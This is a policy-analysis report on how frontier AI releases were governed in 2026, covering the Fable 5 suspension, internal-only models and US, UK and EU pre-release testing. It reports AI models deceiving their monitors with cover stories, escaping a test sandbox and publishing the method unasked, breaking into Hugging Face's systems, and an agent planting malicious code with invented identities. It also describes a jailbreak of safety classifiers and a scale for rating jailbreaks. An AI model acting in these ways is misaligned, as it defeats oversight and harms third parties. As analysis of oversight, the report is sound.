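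The secrecy terms made exclusion worse. Partners' agreements contained confidentiality protections, and Anthropic did not begin telling partners until May that they could generally share findings and tools outside the programme, including with regulators, open-source maintainers and the press. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the partners had asked for these protections because they feared becoming targets. That explains the terms but does not quite excuse them, because those who most needed warnings were outside the programme.

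Anthropic also benefited from withholding the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, finds "elements of a publicity stunt" and recalls that OpenAI drew attention to GPT-2 in 2019 by withholding it as too dangerous. Free credits also introduced dozens of large organisations to a model they would later have to pay for. But the model was good at finding software flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its strongest product. Because a precaution can be both justified and good for business, it would help if someone other than the seller decided how long it should last.

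In this case Anthropic, the seller, made the decision. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and within days the US government forced it to suspend that model.

### Staff who doubt their own models

Employees are among the few people who know how an unreleased model behaves, and a company needs them to build the next one. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people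 monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter, and outsiders can't tell how many people "many" refers to. But neither company denied the problem in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also listed its shares that month, so any employees who owned them stood to lose money by raising an alarm.

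*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July, is better evidence that the concern is widespread. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. About a quarter had signed anonymously. Willison (2026) later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so this was not simply a dispute between staff and management. They wanted the government to make a collective slowdown possible, perhaps because a company that slows down alone can lose its lead. The statement did not ask either company to withhold a particular model.

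Staff can advise their employer, but the public hears from them mainly through leaks and open letters. After the November report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. If they testified, Congress could question them about what they had seen, which isn't possible when they are quoted anonymously.

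### Keeping a model in-house

Both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Anthropic already does this with at least one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use "heavily" for coding and other work and that the company has no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains such exploratory versions. In its August risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also expressed less confidence in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models can do.

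Keeping a model in-house denies it to criminals, and some insiders suggest that outsiders could still benefit from it through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. This approach works if the danger is misuse, as it was with Mythos Preview, but does much less if the danger is the model itself, the main fear of the employees in the November report. Anthropic replied to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released. When Anthropic's researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated test environment, it succeeded and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

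Internal use also gets the least outside attention of any deployment decision. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. No customers or journalists could try the model and report problems. A company that keeps its best models to itself also gains a growing research advantage over everyone else, including the regulators and academics who might check its work.

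The Vroom–Yetton answers differ between the partners, the organisations left out and the companies' staff. Anthropic needed to choose its partners well, and it lacked information about their software but knew whom to ask. The partners shared its aim of fixing flaws and could be expected to welcome access, so the rules required only that Anthropic gather facts from them before deciding. The organisations left out competed for places, and Anthropic did not need their acceptance. If the risk of serious harm makes their acceptance critical, the rules prescribe consulting them as a group. Anthropic could have done this in confidence through a few national cybersecurity agencies, but apparently did not. On internal use, the companies need their staff's acceptance and cannot count on it. The rules prescribe deciding jointly if staff and executives share the same goals, and consulting staff as a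 group if executives now put profit first, as some employees fear. Mills's sources describe plenty of internal debate, but no process that gives employees a share in the decision.

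## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a government overrides a release

The US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release, the clearest example so far of an external veto. Herrera and Nolan (2026) call this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, in *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune account drawing on more than half a dozen people on various sides.

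### From launch to shutdown and back

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous work. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

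The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

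Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

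Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

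Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the company's first changes. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

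### What officials say they asked for

Whether the government objected before the launch is disputed. An administration official told Mills that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both claims could be true if the official meant the calls of 12 June, when the model was already public. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI. The order's reviews were voluntary, so this was at most a warning about what the government expected.

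Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls since before Fable 5 came out, so they already had support in the government when Amazon's finding arrived.

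The two sides also describe the calls of 12 June differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI chief, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sources close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

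Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Mills said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take weeks. Anthropic could patch the jailbreak, but it could do little about the government's defences. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

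### What the evidence supported

WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to help review the finding, and that the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. If the alarm began with Jassy's call, all this took about a day. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

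Anthropic's account of the Amazon report makes the finding look minor. The technique got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more dangerous model. Only Anthropic has published test results, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome. Nearly 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, which described its models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

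The two sides would have judged the bypass differently even if they had agreed on the facts. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon had got into the margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. Sacks held that bypassing the guardrails on a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

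Officials had some reason for caution. Amazon had needed only days to find a breach of the outer margin after thousands of hours of testing, and such a breach is some evidence that the rest is weaker than the developer believes. The model behind the guardrails was also powerful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A suspension was also easy to reverse, as withholding Mythos Preview had been.

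The most useful check was to try the same requests on other public models, which took little effort. Anthropic said that it had done so by the evening of 12 June. If those models gave the same help, suspending Fable 5 could only keep attackers from using some worse technique found later, because they could still get everything Amazon had found from other models. The government left GPT-5.5 on sale, even though Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern.

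The order was also broader than it needed to be. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how, when Mythos 5 partly returned, Lutnick's letter listed approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees. The administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos weeks earlier, so it could have exempted them from the start. Companies and agencies that were using the model to repair their systems lost it for two weeks.

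### What the new safeguard did

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop variations or unrelated jailbreaks.

The new classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but doesn't say how many. Because so few users are attackers, even a small increase can interrupt many harmless sessions for each malicious one. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions a day, 1,000 of them malicious. A classifier that wrongly stops an extra 1% of the harmless sessions interrupts about 100,000 more of them each day, or 100 for every malicious session, even if it catches all the malicious ones. Each interruption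 is minor here, since Opus 4.8 takes over, but most of them affect programmers, including those who fix security holes.

If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, users lost some of the model's usefulness so that it would block help they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had already been criticised for blocking too much, and in August it addressed a similar problem in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, to let more harmless research through.

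### A veto on uncertain legal ground

The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licences. Kessler told the committee that these letters don't necessarily go through the same review, and that this one had not.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal doubt, which is whether letting foreigners use Fable 5 counts as an export. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country is an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that people can train a rival model on Fable 5's answers,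 which would make access almost as good as having the model. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. A lawsuit could have taken months, with the model offline and the company facing criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the order. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that cooperating with the government may prove faster than suing it. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The veto therefore worked without anyone establishing that it was lawful. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

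### Customers, allies and rivals

Anthropic complied in under five hours but did not endorse the order. It wrote that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. To get the controls lifted, it agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, these promises are weak evidence that it had come to agree with the order.

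Customers had no warning. Some developers found their automated work stopped halfway through a task, Mills reports, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones. If the suspension was meant to protect security, moving American companies' work to Chinese models seems at odds with that aim.

Foreign users had the most reason to feel that they had no say in the decision. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that a foreign government then switched off. Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards, but no published account describes American officials asking for its view before they acted. The first organisations to regain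 access to Mythos 5 were all based in the United States, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access with the American government.

The suspension brought Anthropic's competitors some customers, but it also put their releases at risk. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners after officials asked it to. The company wrote that this process should not become "the long-term default". Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

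### Testers and decision-makers

Anthropic said it had worked for ten weeks with the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind the executive order, and had let government testers examine Fable 5 before launch. This was far more consultation than OpenAI had done on any of the releases described above, but it did not prevent the veto.

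*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, offers a reason: Amazon's warning went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. This fits the reporting, although Bessent and Lutnick headed two of the departments that Anthropic says it consulted, so their staff may have known a good deal about its plans. But a company can work with a department on policy, or have its specialists test a safeguard, without the department's head having agreed how much risk to accept. The testers knew that every model has some jailbreaks, but an official who first hears about one from the head of Amazon could easily take it as a sign that the safeguards had failed.

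The administration also had no single view for Anthropic to learn. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By late June, several agencies had approved Fable 5's return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. Before the launch, Anthropic could have asked who could stop the model and what finding would lead them to do so. An agreed answer might not have bound anyone, but seeking one would have exposed the disagreement about minor jailbreaks while there was time to discuss it.

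Sexton's wider complaint is that decisions made this way depend on relationships. The order did not follow a systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than comparable models, and Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of Claude. Sexton asks whether a similar call about GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. If customers suspect that it would not, they have less reason to trust the government when it clears a model. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials' concern extended beyond Anthropic. But those limits also came from a private request to one company, which supports Sexton's point about the process. Sexton would replace this process with a mandatory review before release. That would be slower, and the government would still need an emergency power for dangers that emerge after launch, but it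 could make officials state their reasons.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools already do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
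| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or the finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula misses a danger, such as a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, but they may not lower it.

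Applying the scale to Amazon's finding would have made the disagreement testable. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic reported, there was no capability gain and the level was 0. If the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, as officials told Fox Business, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. Government testers could have checked which account was right by running the same requests on several models.

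The capability criterion, however, measures a jailbreak against what other tools can do at the time, so one company's lax safeguards make everyone else's jailbreaks seem less serious. If every developer let its models drift towards more dangerous abilities, each new jailbreak could look harmless by comparison. The criterion also doesn't account for officials' more reasonable worry that a small breach may be a sign of larger ones.

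The draft also does not say who assigns the score when a company and a government disagree, or at what level a government should act. Its main authors sell AI models, although Anthropic has invited criticism from academics and civil society. Still, a shared scale would have let officials and the company argue on 12 June about something more specific than whether a jailbreak was "serious".

The Vroom–Yetton model prescribes different procedures for Anthropic's release and the government's order. For the release, quality mattered, and Anthropic needed but could not count on the acceptance of officials who could stop it. Those officials also disagreed among themselves. The rules therefore prescribe consulting them as a group, or deciding jointly with them if they shared the company's goals. Anthropic had officials test the AI model and worked with several agencies, but no published account describes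 a meeting where those with the power to stop the release discussed it together. For the order, quality mattered and officials lacked information, but they knew which tests to run. They did not share Anthropic's commercial goals, and legal penalties made its compliance nearly certain. The rules required them only to gather facts before deciding, which they did hurriedly, from Amazon, the NSA and a few tense calls with Anthropic. However, sudden withdrawal could seriously harm hospitals and other users. If that makes their acceptance critical, the rules prescribe consulting them as a group, and a 90-minute deadline left no time to do so.

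## Government testing before release in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American officials stopped Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, when customers had already built work around it. To influence a release without that disruption, a government needs access to the model beforehand. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a way to get that access.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
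|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order and agreements, both voluntary | Voluntary agreements | AI Act, which is binding |
| What officials get before launch | Access for up to 30 days before other partners | Access on terms agreed with each developer | Notice that a very large model exists, and a risk report by launch |
| Main risks covered | Cyberattacks under the order; biological and chemical weapons too at the federal testing centre | Dangerous capabilities, misuse and weak safeguards | "Systemic" risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
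| Power to stop a release | None in the order, though officials have used export controls | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| What the public sees | Very little | Some test reports | Summaries of training data |

### The American review

President Trump signed the order behind the American review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. It gave several agencies 60 days to draw up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

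A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when a staged release begins, possibly weeks before the public gets the model. In terms of the five decision processes, the company still decides on the release after gathering facts from the government, but the choice of early partners is close to a joint decision. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models. Critics of Anthropic's partner list for Claude Mythos Preview had wanted something similar.

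The NSA's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the framework would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump was due to sign a broader earlier draft on 21 May but pulled out, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives.

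How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to companies that decline it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much administrative structure it creates, including a review window managed by the government. The Fable 5 shutdown, ten days after Trump signed the order, showed developers that officials can force a shutdown without a review.

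Outsiders cannot judge the review. The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. There is no official list of the models reviewed, though Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Groups from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

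Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which techniques officials worry about. But these risks don't justify hiding how long a review typically takes, which models have been reviewed, or what happens after a bad result.

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement in the autumn, after reports of AI agents getting out of their makers' control. On 29 September it signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A new White House task force then told developers to report security incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts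 work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies choose and pay these auditors, so the accord gives the government less direct knowledge of a model than the June order does.

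### The federal testing centre

Most American testing before 2026 was done by a small centre in the Commerce Department, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre access to models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also hand over versions with weaker safeguards and that the centre can test in classified settings.

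The centre's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns lost the director's job within days in April 2026. According to the Washington Post, this was because White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, although Burns had given up shares in the company to take the post. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

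The centre has also moved closer to the president. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, former officials told the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan for three senior staff to answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, a credible explanation given that agencies disagreed over Fable 5 for weeks. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings awkward for the industry, while supporters hope that the centre will gain influence and money. The centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders cannot check which side is right.

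In late June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it became law, a president could no longer close the centre by reorganising a department. A separate bipartisan draft, which the law firm Pillsbury mentions, would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily suspend some state laws. That carries a risk for the public, because California and New York already have laws on frontier models, while the federal review is voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that those which passed mostly mirror what companies already do. On that evidence, suspending the state laws would remove modest duties, but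 ones that companies cannot drop when they become inconvenient.

### Britain's access by agreement

Britain has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, relies on agreements with companies and on being useful to them. It has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute reports problems to the developer, which tries to fix them and sends back the result.

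This arrangement gave the institute deep access for a time. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had tested both Mythos and Fable before release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

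On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the British testers before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said this was because the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and it told the institute that nobody outside the country had access. This mostly restates the decision. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company had also limited Mythos 5 to American organisations, and the institute had still tested that model.

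Politico gave a fuller explanation three weeks later, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that American officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which is consistent with that policy if the American review of Astra finished first.

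The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the lack of a pre-launch test of Mythos 5.1. He told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, and that its relationships with developers let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code. The institute had switched off the safeguards and allowed internet access, so the runs did not resemble normal use. Anthropic later reported that severely harmful actions had fallen from about 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The missing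 test mattered because the institute had already recorded the older model's unauthorised actions and was well placed to check that improvement.

Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations after that episode, which may have contributed to its decision, though neither side has said so.

The restriction was short-lived. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that Washington had dropped its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In December the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing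 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, so the institute was again getting model versions that were unavailable to the public.

### Duties without clearance in the European Union

Of the three arrangements, only the EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will. It must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

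A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on these requirements. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept in at least four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It compares each model with those limits and normally has independent evaluators test it. By the time the model goes on the market, the signatory must send a report to the Commission's AI Office.

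Apart from outright prohibitions such as the ban on nudification apps, a company can release a model on the day it files the report, because the AI Office does not have to approve it first. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The system relies on developers expecting the Commission to use these powers, so it works best on companies with business to lose in Europe.

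Early compliance was patchy even with the Act's easy requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. On the first day of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed 39 summaries and found another 20 missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, without saying which edition, so nobody can tell which pages went into a model.

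The law also doesn't guarantee that European officials get the model itself before launch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September after the Commission raised the matter with Anthropic, MLex reports. By then the model was three months old, and Anthropic had released its successor.

### Models that never leave the company

All three arrangements are built around release, but frontier companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house first. The American review covers models that a developer plans to give to trusted partners, so the 30-day period never starts for a model kept in-house. The EU's Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and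 nobody's rights are affected.

Whether an internal model meets those conditions is open to dispute. Anthropic's staff use its unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, and the Commission could argue that this work is essential to the products Anthropic sells. An internal model that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, plainly affects outsiders. But the Commission would have to show that a model meets the conditions before it could use its powers, and it may learn about the model only after an incident.

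In the United States, Congress has struggled to get basic facts. After Anthropic disclosed several security incidents in July, Greg Casar asked the company how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside the container meant to hold it. Casar (2026) complained in September that Anthropic had not answered or released the logs. California's frontier AI law goes a little further than the federal government, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The September accord also covers internal use, and its signatories agreed to controls that keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". The auditors the companies hire will know far more about internal use than any official.

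Britain's voluntary system has given the government deeper access than the binding European one, because Anthropic was willing to show the institute models in development. A company can withdraw that access whenever it likes, which is a serious weakness when there is a model it would rather not discuss.

### How long Europe waits

Companies often blame European rules when a product reaches Europe late. According to Euronews (2026), they most often cite the EU's digital markets law, the AI Act and data protection rules. The best evidence on these delays comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's EU and UK release dates with the American one and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

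In the study, 11% of releases arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7% did in Britain. Meta's rates were higher, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. The only top-ranked model that reached European users late was Claude 3 Opus. Its web version arrived 71 days late, although European developers could use the model through the API from the start. Delays became rarer over time, and between January and May 2026 no publicly released model reached either market late.

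GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it found, or 82%, mainly to regulation. The 68 appear to count a release twice if it was late in both markets. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially rules on training with personal data. It affected models that handle images, audio or video more often than text models.

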